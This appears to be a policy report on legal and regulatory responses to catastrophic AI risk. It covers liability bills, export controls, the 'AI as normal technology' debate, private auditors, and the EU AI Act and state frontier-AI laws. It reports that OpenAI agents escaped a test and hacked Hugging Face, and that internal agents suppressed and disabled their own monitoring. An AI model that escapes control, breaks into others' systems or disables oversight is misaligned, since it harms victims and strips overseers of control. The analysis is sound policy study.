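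Prosecutors could try to bridge this gap with wilful blindness, a doctrine that treats people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack. A prosecutor might have a case if managers saw the signs and chose not to look further, but the doctrine would not cover monitoring that was merely poor.

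According to Infobae, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that reviews of the logs show the systems followed instructions and did not act on their own. His claim would help a prosecutor only if the instructions covered breaking in. If the agents were told to solve a hard problem and did so by hacking, the gap would remain.

### What two bills would change

On 1 October Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make operators liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent they built could hack.

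OpenAI both developed and operated the models that attacked Hugging Face. It could hardly claim that it had no reason to know about their hacking ability, because City & State PA (2026) reports that it was testing that ability at the time. A trial would therefore be mainly about OpenAI's safeguards, including how the test environment failed and why the monitoring didn't stop the agents sooner. Jurors would not have to decide whether anybody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face.

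The bill would also let the federal and state attorneys general sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. A court could then intervene before the damage was done, but only after someone had attempted a hack or agreed to carry one out. Because the bill is about hacking, it would not cover a model that helped a criminal design a pathogen. Bailey doubts that amending the Act would help even with hacking, since such laws are supposed to apply equally to every technology.

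Hawley says he doesn't know whether AI threatens humanity's existence. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he thinks companies shouldn't be able to call their products uncontrollable and still escape responsibility for the harm they cause. His bill therefore doesn't depend on the argument from severity, which may be one reason it has support from both parties.

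The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan released in draft on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A third party, such as a patient whose records an agent has taken, may have no contract with the developer. Dickinson Wright notes that a major AI provider's standard terms now make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms can move a loss from the developer to its customer, but they can't take away the rights of third parties who never agreed to them.

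Both bills would strengthen the incentive to take care, but neither would solve the judgment-proof problem.

### Powers that worked quickly

In June 2026, the American government took two of the world's most capable models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, offline. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from wide release in April because of its hacking ability, and later released Fable 5 as a scaled-back version. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models, which forced Anthropic to disable both. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* says the suspension lasted nearly three weeks.

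Export law could have this effect because giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. Anthropic presumably couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it shut everyone out. Officials could move fast because Congress has exempted export controls from the usual duty to consult the public first. Courts also have limited power to review these controls.

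The same features make export controls a poor substitute for a safety law. They restrict who receives a technology, so they would not have stopped American staff from running a test on American servers, and an escape like July's can begin with such a test. The government can also impose them without publishing a safety standard that the developer has failed to meet. Without such a standard, outsiders can't easily tell whether a restriction reflects a model's danger or a political quarrel, especially since the administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February.

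Bank supervisors also acted early. PYMNTS reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, and that some organisations hit by the AI companies' agents never noticed. The European Central Bank could set this deadline without proving that a bank had broken the law or waiting for customers to lose money, because it supervises these banks continuously and can make them hold more capital or restrict their business if their controls are weak.

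These examples show that governments can respond to AI without a new statute. But the powers they used, over exports and banks, are closer to strong oversight than to lawsuits or consumer protection. Export control is a licensing system, and a bank can't operate without a licence. Officials could act before any harm occurred because legislatures had already given them these powers. No American agency has a comparable general power over the training of AI models.

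### The case for enforcing existing law

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, argues that existing law applies to AI companies, including product-liability, negligence and consumer-protection law. She notes that several judges have let such claims against AI companies proceed past the first stage. Khan wants state and federal authorities to hold executives accountable immediately for the break-ins. She thinks companies that talk of self-regulation are repeating what Meta did when it began its own oversight schemes around 2018. Jury trials later revealed that Meta had concealed evidence of serious harm to children.

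Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, goes further in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), arguing that AI companies use talk of catastrophe to escape the law. They have asked for immunity from antitrust law, a regulator only for AI, and federal rules that override state rules. Each would replace a familiar legal duty with an arrangement the companies could control more easily. She cites Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, as a precedent. In her view, it blocked ordinary negligence and product-liability claims for three decades.

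Her worry about state law has some basis. AFP reports that a bill Anthropic drafted in October would override certain state laws, such as California's. But a legislature could create a new regulator while leaving state law and private lawsuits untouched.

Teachout also explains how existing law might prevent a catastrophe without an official inspecting a model. A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can stop the sale if it doesn't. She expects that if a company admits its product might destroy civilisation, investors will refuse to fund it and the company won't build it.

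Anthropic warned of existential risks to humanity in its leaked prospectus. Infobae reports that the company also said in its SEC filing that the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models. Anthropic still listed its shares in November, and investors evidently thought the possible profits justified the risk. The SEC couldn't protect everyone else, because its job in a share sale is to make sure companies disclose their risks, however large.

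Her argument for having many enforcers has held up better. She wants state attorneys general and private citizens to be able to sue, so that winning over one federal agency wouldn't protect a company from everyone else. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the July attack. California and Florida, whose attorneys general belong to opposite parties, have both gone to court against the company. Lawsuits can also uncover dangers that regulators miss, as when injured patients forced drugmakers to disclose side effects.

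Clément Delangue is the chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. Townhall (2026) quotes him as saying in September that "a lot of the legal frameworks are already here" and that he wasn't sure new regulation was needed. He wants authorities to enforce the law on cyberattacks and adapt it to AI, with penalties that reflect both the damage and the risk to society. His experience deserves weight on hacking, where the victim usually survives and can help investigators, but he was not discussing a harm that no victim would survive.

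Neither Khan nor Teachout thinks existing law is enough by itself. Khan says Congress will need to legislate, and suggests mandatory testing of advanced systems, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies. Teachout wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, more rights for private citizens to sue, and additional safety laws. They mainly object to proposals that would replace existing law with something new.

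### Late enforcement and its alternatives

The American authorities investigating the break-ins have mostly acted after harm. Bonta found about 50 undisclosed incidents, which shows that existing investigative powers can work well, but he began using them only after the attack on Hugging Face. He sued for public nuisance about four months after the attack, and a ruling could take years. A public nuisance case that Californian local governments brought against paint companies over lead in homes ran from 2000 to 2019.

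Enforcement also depends on who holds office. Khan herself writes that Trump's administration has stopped enforcing laws against wealthy interests. An essay in Common Dreams calls criminal liability the simplest way to control AI companies, but expects nothing useful from the present Justice Department and looks to the states instead. The author also doubts that a new regulator would do better under this administration. This doubt is fair because strong oversight also needs willing enforcers. A law can reduce the problem by requiring certain steps, such as a test before every release, whether or not a prosecutor takes an interest.

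The same essay compares careless AI testing to drunk driving. The comparison is a better argument for new law than for relying on existing law. Driving with too much alcohol in the blood is an offence whether or not anyone gets hurt, and police can measure the alcohol at the roadside. No general American statute sets a similar limit for testing a dangerous model.

Serious AI safety failures can occur without anyone breaking a general law. In early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. This may be a more worrying sign that developers could lose control of AI than the theft of five datasets. Yet an agent that disables its own developer's monitoring has not necessarily entered anyone else's computer, injured a customer or deceived an investor. Bonta mentions the episode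 in his complaint, but his case also relies on harm to outsiders and on what OpenAI told the public.

Florida has asked for the order that would come closest to preventing such dangers. Its attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, on grounds including negligence, deceptive practices and public nuisance, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports. The state now wants a temporary injunction that would, among other things, bar OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". If a judge granted it, OpenAI would need something very like a licence to develop new models, imposed under general law. The judge, without a regulator's technical staff, would then have to decide who could approve the guardrails and what standard they should meet, and the decision would bind only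 OpenAI.

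## The case that ordinary tools and resilience are enough

Supporters of existing law would rather leave hard questions about AI to judges than to a new regulator. John Chisholm argues in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (2026) that thousands of judges settling real disputes learn more than a central authority writing rules for hypothetical ones. In 2024, for example, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a refund policy its chatbot had invented, without needing an AI statute.

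Chisholm also thinks regulators have an incentive to be too cautious. They face hearings and bad press if a drug they approved kills somebody, but nobody can name the patients who died waiting for a good drug they delayed. Large companies can afford such delays better than startups can. American rules still require operators to keep their drones in sight unless they obtain a waiver, and Amazon can more easily afford to seek one than a new company can.

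As an exception, he would let lawmakers act before anyone is hurt if they name the danger, explain why current law falls short and fit the remedy to the gap. Supporters of new law can meet these conditions in at least one case, because a developer can lose control of its agents during testing without breaking any general American statute.

### Trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended learning from experience. He contrasted anticipation, in which authorities try to predict and prevent dangers, with resilience, the capacity to absorb, contain and recover from harm. He thought modern societies relied far too heavily on anticipation.

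One of his reasons was that the same activity is often both dangerous and protective. Joggers are more likely to have a heart attack while running than while sitting, but regular running lowers their overall risk. An official who considered only the risk during a run would forbid something that saves lives. AI may be similar, since a model that finds software flaws helps people who want to repair them as well as people who want to exploit them.

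Anticipation can also waste effort on dangers that never arrive. A government might spend heavily to guard against an engineered pathogen and then face a cyberattack. Spare hospital beds, backup generators and money would help in either case. People in richer societies generally live longer, and Wildavsky argued that a costly precaution could make everyone poorer and so kill more people than it saved.

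He accepted anticipation for dangers that are likely and well understood. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and how it would happen, so his reasoning favours resilience. But the philosopher Robert Goodin, writing about nuclear power, argued that trial and error is suitable only if people have good reason to expect small errors that they can notice and correct in time. Known AI failures have been small so far, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that the next one will be small too.

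### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who call extinction probabilities meaningless, apply similar reasoning to AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They treat AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic new policies. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

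The case begins with how slowly technologies spread. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it. Generative AI reached people faster, but many used it lightly. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used it, yet it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

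AI spreads most slowly where mistakes can kill people. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, regulators and other institutions to remain cautious and to have decades to adapt.

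Slow adoption gives much less protection against attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that a criminal doesn't have to wait for organisations to change their habits. Their argument about misuse depends instead on the many steps it takes to get from a model's answer to a catastrophe.

A password thief might ask a model for a persuasive email. The request can look the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so training the model to refuse will either block honest users or miss criminals. But email filters, browser warnings and staff training can still stop the theft. A bioterrorist likewise needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions, and companies that make synthetic DNA can check what their customers order. If an attack had five stages and defenders stopped half of the remaining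 attempts at each one, only 1 attempt in 32 would succeed.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar barriers to stop a misaligned system, one that acts against its developer's or user's intentions. Organisations don't hand important decisions to software that has failed at minor ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. A system might deceive people by behaving well until it had more power, but the two regard this as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining the model's internal workings and limiting what it can do.

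Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because it may turn out to be zero. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor hope research will do the same for misalignment. But the astronomers knew which measurements to take and had seven years to take them, while AI researchers can't count on knowing what to measure or having that much time.

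### Resilience over restriction

Because experts are unlikely to agree about these dangers, Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions proved wrong. They recommend measures that would be useful whether or not superintelligence arrives: early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and stronger defences against cyberattacks and pathogens.

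They oppose nonproliferation, their term for keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on publishing model weights. Knowledge of how to build models is already widespread, and training costs keep falling, so governments would need ever more intrusive controls. If these controls worked, many products would depend on the same few models and share their flaws. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely partly because most computers ran Microsoft Windows.

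They also object to such restrictions on principle, arguing that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who fears AI could reply that reasonable people can also reject a risk of death that a company imposes on them without asking.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features that make government action "extraordinary": it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated the harm, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification has to be. A licensing system that Congress enacted to prevent misuse would have the first two but not the third. A licence to prevent loss of control would be easier to justify, because the developer would be directly responsible for the harm.

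Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical example is encryption. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive branch later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people do have also been free for years. They helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were painful, and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites before defences improved.

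The July attack on Hugging Face offers some support for keeping models widely available. Marcus writes in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that Chinese models with published weights helped Hugging Face limit the attack. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Hindustan Times in *‘Primarily a PR story’* that people can use the ability to find flaws to harden systems as well as break into them. But Marcus points out that attackers could use similar models with the safeguards removed, and considers the net effect hard to assess.

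Published weights are also the hardest case for a policy that is meant to do no harm even if it turns out to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend cautiously promoting open models for now and being ready to change course, but promoting them can't be undone once people have copied the weights, because a government can't recall those copies.

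Resilience is often recommended alongside the ordinary tools, but unlike them it needs public spending and sometimes new law. Narayanan and Kapoor support compulsory disclosure, the mildest kind of strong oversight, and their example of a market that rewards safety also involves licensing, a stronger kind. Waymo, the most careful of the large self-driving car companies, did best commercially, while its rival Cruise was set to close. Narayanan and Kapoor think Cruise fell behind largely because regulators revoked its licence.

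### What changed after the break-ins

On 14 September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan revised some of their views in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking.

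These are substantial concessions. Their original essay assumed that risks come mainly from widespread use of AI, so slow adoption would leave time to deal with them. But the attack on Hugging Face began during a test, and slow adoption by customers such as hospitals gives a developer no extra time if it loses control of a model in its own laboratory.

They still regard the break-ins mainly as a security failure, and think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the one at Hugging Face. They want more research on these methods, tools that put existing research into practice, and standards for how AI companies govern themselves. They also want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. Since they accept that companies neglected available methods, their proposals raise the question of who would enforce the standards.

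They argue that the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. Agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding it, and the public reaction was fierce. If this pattern continues, society will get warnings in time to respond. The pattern is real, but it comes from incidents that people discovered. Some victims never noticed the break-ins, and an agent that hid its traces well would not appear in the evidence.

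### Private overseers

Dean Ball agrees that a central regulator would struggle to keep up with AI, but he doesn't think policing harmful uses is enough. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that governments authorise and supervise several private bodies to certify that frontier developers meet a heightened standard of care. Taking part would be voluntary, and people could not sue a participating developer for harm caused by customers who misused its models.

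Ball wants the bodies to oversee companies rather than individual models, because developers change models almost weekly and technical thresholds soon become outdated. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, so governments could see which approach worked best. The bodies could also pass safety information between developers, who might otherwise risk breaking antitrust law by sharing it directly.

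Critics of the proposal sometimes underestimate how much ordinary legal pressure it keeps on developers. It protects them from lawsuits over customers' misuse, but OpenAI could presumably still face a claim for what its own agents did to Hugging Face. Consumer-protection and civil-rights laws would also still apply.

But developers have the least incentive to join where the potential harm is greatest. A developer that could never pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe gains little from protection against claims that exceed its assets, so it would join mainly to avoid smaller lawsuits. Competition between overseers could also recreate a problem seen in Gujarat, where pollution auditors reported more honestly once plants stopped choosing them. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against overseers lowering their standards to attract developers, but these would depend on the government being willing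 to discipline lenient overseers.

Ball was later the main staff drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan, according to Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. By November 2026 he worked for OpenAI, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter, *AI #193*. OpenAI would benefit from the legal protection, but Ball proposed it before he joined.

### Four earlier dangers

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by environmental writers in Breakthrough Journal, argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and the necessary measures are usually less sweeping than either alarmists or their critics expect. The record of earlier technological dangers gives this view some support.

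| Danger | Tools in place | Harm feared or suffered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, from 1975 | Conditions on research funding, but no national licensing law | Altered bacteria that escape and cause disease | No known epidemic |
| Year-2000 software fault | Disclosure and repair by companies, with checks by some supervisors | Failures of power, banking and transport | Scattered and mostly minor failures |
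| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Company audits, liability and factory inspections | Release of poisonous gas over a city | Thousands of deaths |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Boards, auditors, existing law and bank supervision | Collapse of the banking system | Deep recession, despite huge public rescues |

In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses might escape. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned these into guidelines in 1976, with four levels of physical containment and a ban on some experiments. Researchers who broke the rules could lose their grants. Congress considered several bills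 but passed none, and the NIH relaxed the rules within a few years as evidence of safety grew.

Asilomar is good evidence that scientists will accept strict limits without a licensing law. But the danger was much smaller than they had feared, so nobody knows whether the same rules would have contained a serious one. Frontier developers also get most of their money from investors, who do not impose comparable safety conditions. And the scientists stopped before any accident, so the episode supports acting early as much as it supports light regulation.

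The year-2000 fault arose because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might read 2000 as 1900. American companies and public bodies spent roughly $100 billion on the problem. Securities regulators made listed companies disclose their preparations, a 1998 law gave some legal protection to companies that shared information, and bank supervisors checked that banks were ready. The failures that followed were mostly small, although a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

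Companies repaired the Y2K bug because they knew what the fault was, when it would occur and that their own business would suffer if they did nothing. AI developers don't know exactly what fault would lead to loss of control or when it would occur, and most of the harm would fall on other people. It is also unclear how much harm the Y2K repairs prevented, because countries such as Italy spent far less and had few serious problems.

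Bhopal was a clear failure of audits and liability. The pesticide plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Engineers from the parent company inspected it in 1982 and warned that poisonous material could escape. Union Carbide has maintained that the plant dealt with their findings. Yet on the night of the leak in December 1984, the refrigeration for the storage tanks was off, and the flare that should have burned escaping gas was out of service. The company settled for $470 million in 1989, or about $800 for each of the roughly 570,000 people Indian authorities eventually recognised as victims.

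At Bhopal, the threat of lawsuits evidently hadn't made the company careful enough, and the audit hadn't led to adequate protection. But the plant also operated under government licences, and state inspectors had the right to enter it. The disaster therefore shows that ordinary tools can fail to prevent a large harm to strangers, but it doesn't show that licensing would prevent one.

In 2008 boards and auditors missed a danger that had built up across many companies. Lehman Brothers' auditors approved its accounts in January, and the bank collapsed in September. Private rating agencies had given top ratings to thousands of mortgage securities. American regulators had recognised these agencies, but the companies selling the securities paid their fees. A public inquiry found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its highest rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Ball's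 private overseers would need a much better way of staying independent than the rating agencies had.

The financial crisis is poor evidence for strong oversight, because the large commercial banks already had licences and resident government supervisors. It is better evidence for resilience, because deposit insurance stopped most ordinary savers from panicking, and central banks and finance ministries lent or spent enough to keep the remaining banks open. They could do this because the crisis had left governments intact.

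### The missing failures

Thousands died at Bhopal and millions of people lost their jobs after the 2008 financial crisis, but courts, journalists and legislatures survived to investigate what had gone wrong. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to investigate it. Past cases can therefore show how ordinary tools perform against harms that society survives, including very large ones, but not how they would perform against one that killed everyone.

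Suppose 100 civilisations each develop a technology with a 20 percent chance of destroying them. About 80 would survive, and historians in each could truthfully report that no technology had ever destroyed their civilisation. They could not tell from that record whether the danger had been 20 percent or zero. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect an "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper.

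Nobody has tested ordinary tools against extinction, which weakens the claim that societies will cope with AI by trial and error because they coped with earlier technologies that way. Smaller accidents can still reveal how often safeguards fail, provided that people find out about them, and a long run of small accidents without a large one is some evidence that large ones are rare. Nobody has tested licences against extinction either, so the missing record doesn't favour them.

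Resilience also depends on people and institutions that survive the first failure, and a civilisation-scale harm might leave too few of them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a sufficiently large company with poor safety practices "might take down civilization with it". They propose preventing any company from becoming that powerful, which requires governments to act before the failure.

### Keeping pace

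Defences that work today may not hold against better attackers. In the earlier example of a five-stage attack, defenders stopped half of all attempts at each stage, so about 3 percent of attacks succeeded. If AI raised attackers' chance of passing each stage to 80 percent, about 33 percent would succeed. To restore the original protection, defenders would have to improve the five barriers or increase their number to 16. The calculation also assumes that the barriers fail independently, but safeguards against AI may not.

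Defenders get better tools too, but installing them can take a decade even when everyone agrees on them, and hospitals and small towns are often last. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that in December 2026 the American government and companies including Amazon, Apple and Google called for a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The government had published its first standards for this in August 2024 and expected the transition to last until 2035.

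The time available to adapt could also shrink. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes fears that AI could train a more powerful successor without human help as early as the summer of 2027. If that happened, attackers' tools might improve between one government budget and the next. The forecast is uncertain, and the slow spread of earlier technologies may be a better guide. But a strategy that depends on having decades to adapt would work badly if the forecast were right.

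Governments have a poor record of paying for resilience even when they have time. In a World Bank presentation, Narayanan summarised preparations for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." He and Kapoor sounded much less confident in October 2026, when they wrote in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* that it was reasonable to believe policymakers were "drastically underinvesting" in protection against AI risks.

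Kapoor and Narayanan use pandemics as their main example. A 2019 report warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person each year. That would be roughly $8 billion to $16 billion a year worldwide. Governments mostly ignored such advice before Covid-19 and funded only a fraction of what was needed afterwards. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that voters reward politicians more for relief than for preparation.

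Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that markets will provide the missing protection, because companies and insurers are bad at pricing rare disasters whose costs fall on others. Narayanan has taught students that a chain of failures could take down essentially the whole internet for a long time. He and Kapoor consider Amodei's warning about agents seizing the internet somewhat exaggerated but worth studying. They still prefer resilience, but these admissions make it hard to argue that existing resilience is enough.

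In one sign of progress, the United States had a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA in November 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Such screening would help against any pathogen, whether or not AI had designed it. But it is only one barrier, and it offers no protection against a model that escapes control and attacks computers.

Restrictions on AI companies could give other defences time to catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that models with published weights trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so they think governments should use that time to strengthen defences. They consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention and accept that, if done well, it could help defenders prepare for new capabilities. But a developer in a hurry can decline a voluntary test, and a few months' warning is useful only if it reaches the people who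 run hospitals and power grids.

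## What enacted AI laws require for catastrophic risk

Developers can decline voluntary tests, but the law now requires the largest ones to take some other safety measures. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws aimed at the gravest harms from frontier models. These laws set out how bad a harm must be before special duties apply, what those duties are, and what happens to a company that ignores them.

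### Europe's rules for systemic risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". The term covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale and significantly affect the European market. That effect may come from a model's wide reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so it would cover extinction but also much milder harms.

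The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations (10 trillion trillion) to train it. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can add smaller models that it considers equally capable. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft and attack.

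A code of practice published in July 2025 supplies most of the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories must examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must decide in advance how much risk they would accept, and go ahead with a model only if it stays within that limit. Each company sets its own limit, at least in the first instance. The code follows the graded approach, under which the depth of an assessment should match the risk. It also adopts a mild form of the precautionary principle. Where the science doesn't yet allow a complete assessment, signatories should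 take into account how fast models are improving and spreading.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission could keep a model off the European market, but it has no express power to halt a training run in California.

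### Three similar state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very harmful incident. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. It must also happen in one of three ways:

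- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, much like the marginal-risk test Martin Casado wants. It also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, so the law does not address the fear that a state might misuse powerful AI. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

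A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. Most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger.

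SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only internally. Every three months, large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use. California therefore learns more about unreleased models than it would under a law that covered only released products, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a developer from using them.

The revenue threshold exempts small companies, even one that builds a dangerous model. California's legislators noted that smaller developers might pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation might then be necessary.

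New York and Illinois have largely copied California's definitions. The final text of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) allows 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which can add new reporting requirements without returning to the legislature. California and Illinois protect safety staff who report dangers, but the RAISE Act has no such protection.

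From January 2027, both New York and Illinois will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Officials can ask for more information, but neither law makes filing conditional on evidence that the model is safe, so the requirement is more like registration than a safety licence. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

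### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies compulsory annual audits as the most significant difference between Illinois' SB 315 and the other two laws. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty to publish a framework also starts in 2028, but its other main duties start earlier. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay allows time to build the expertise the audits will need.

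The auditor must be able to see unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

These rules are stricter than the White House accord's. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including the framework the developer wrote for itself. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, but doesn't have to judge whether the model is safe enough to release. Developers still choose their own auditors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat once did. If the auditor finds that a developer has broken its framework, the state can sue for a fine, but nobody has to hold the model back.

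In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors. One of them, SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove one, for instance over a conflict of interest. The law expressly doesn't require any developer to use one. If a developer does use one and is sued over harm from its AI, it can cite the audit in court, and the court must treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive.

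AB 1405 goes further than SB 813 in regulating auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct certain AI audits in California without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must meet independence standards and can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. However, SB 53 still doesn't require developers of the most powerful models to hire an auditor.

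The table compares the six laws.

| Law | Harm covered | Who has duties | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, with no minimum number of victims | Developers of models presumed to pose it above 10^25 calculations | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, maintain security | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, on the European market |
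| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework, publish risk summaries, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | None in the Act |
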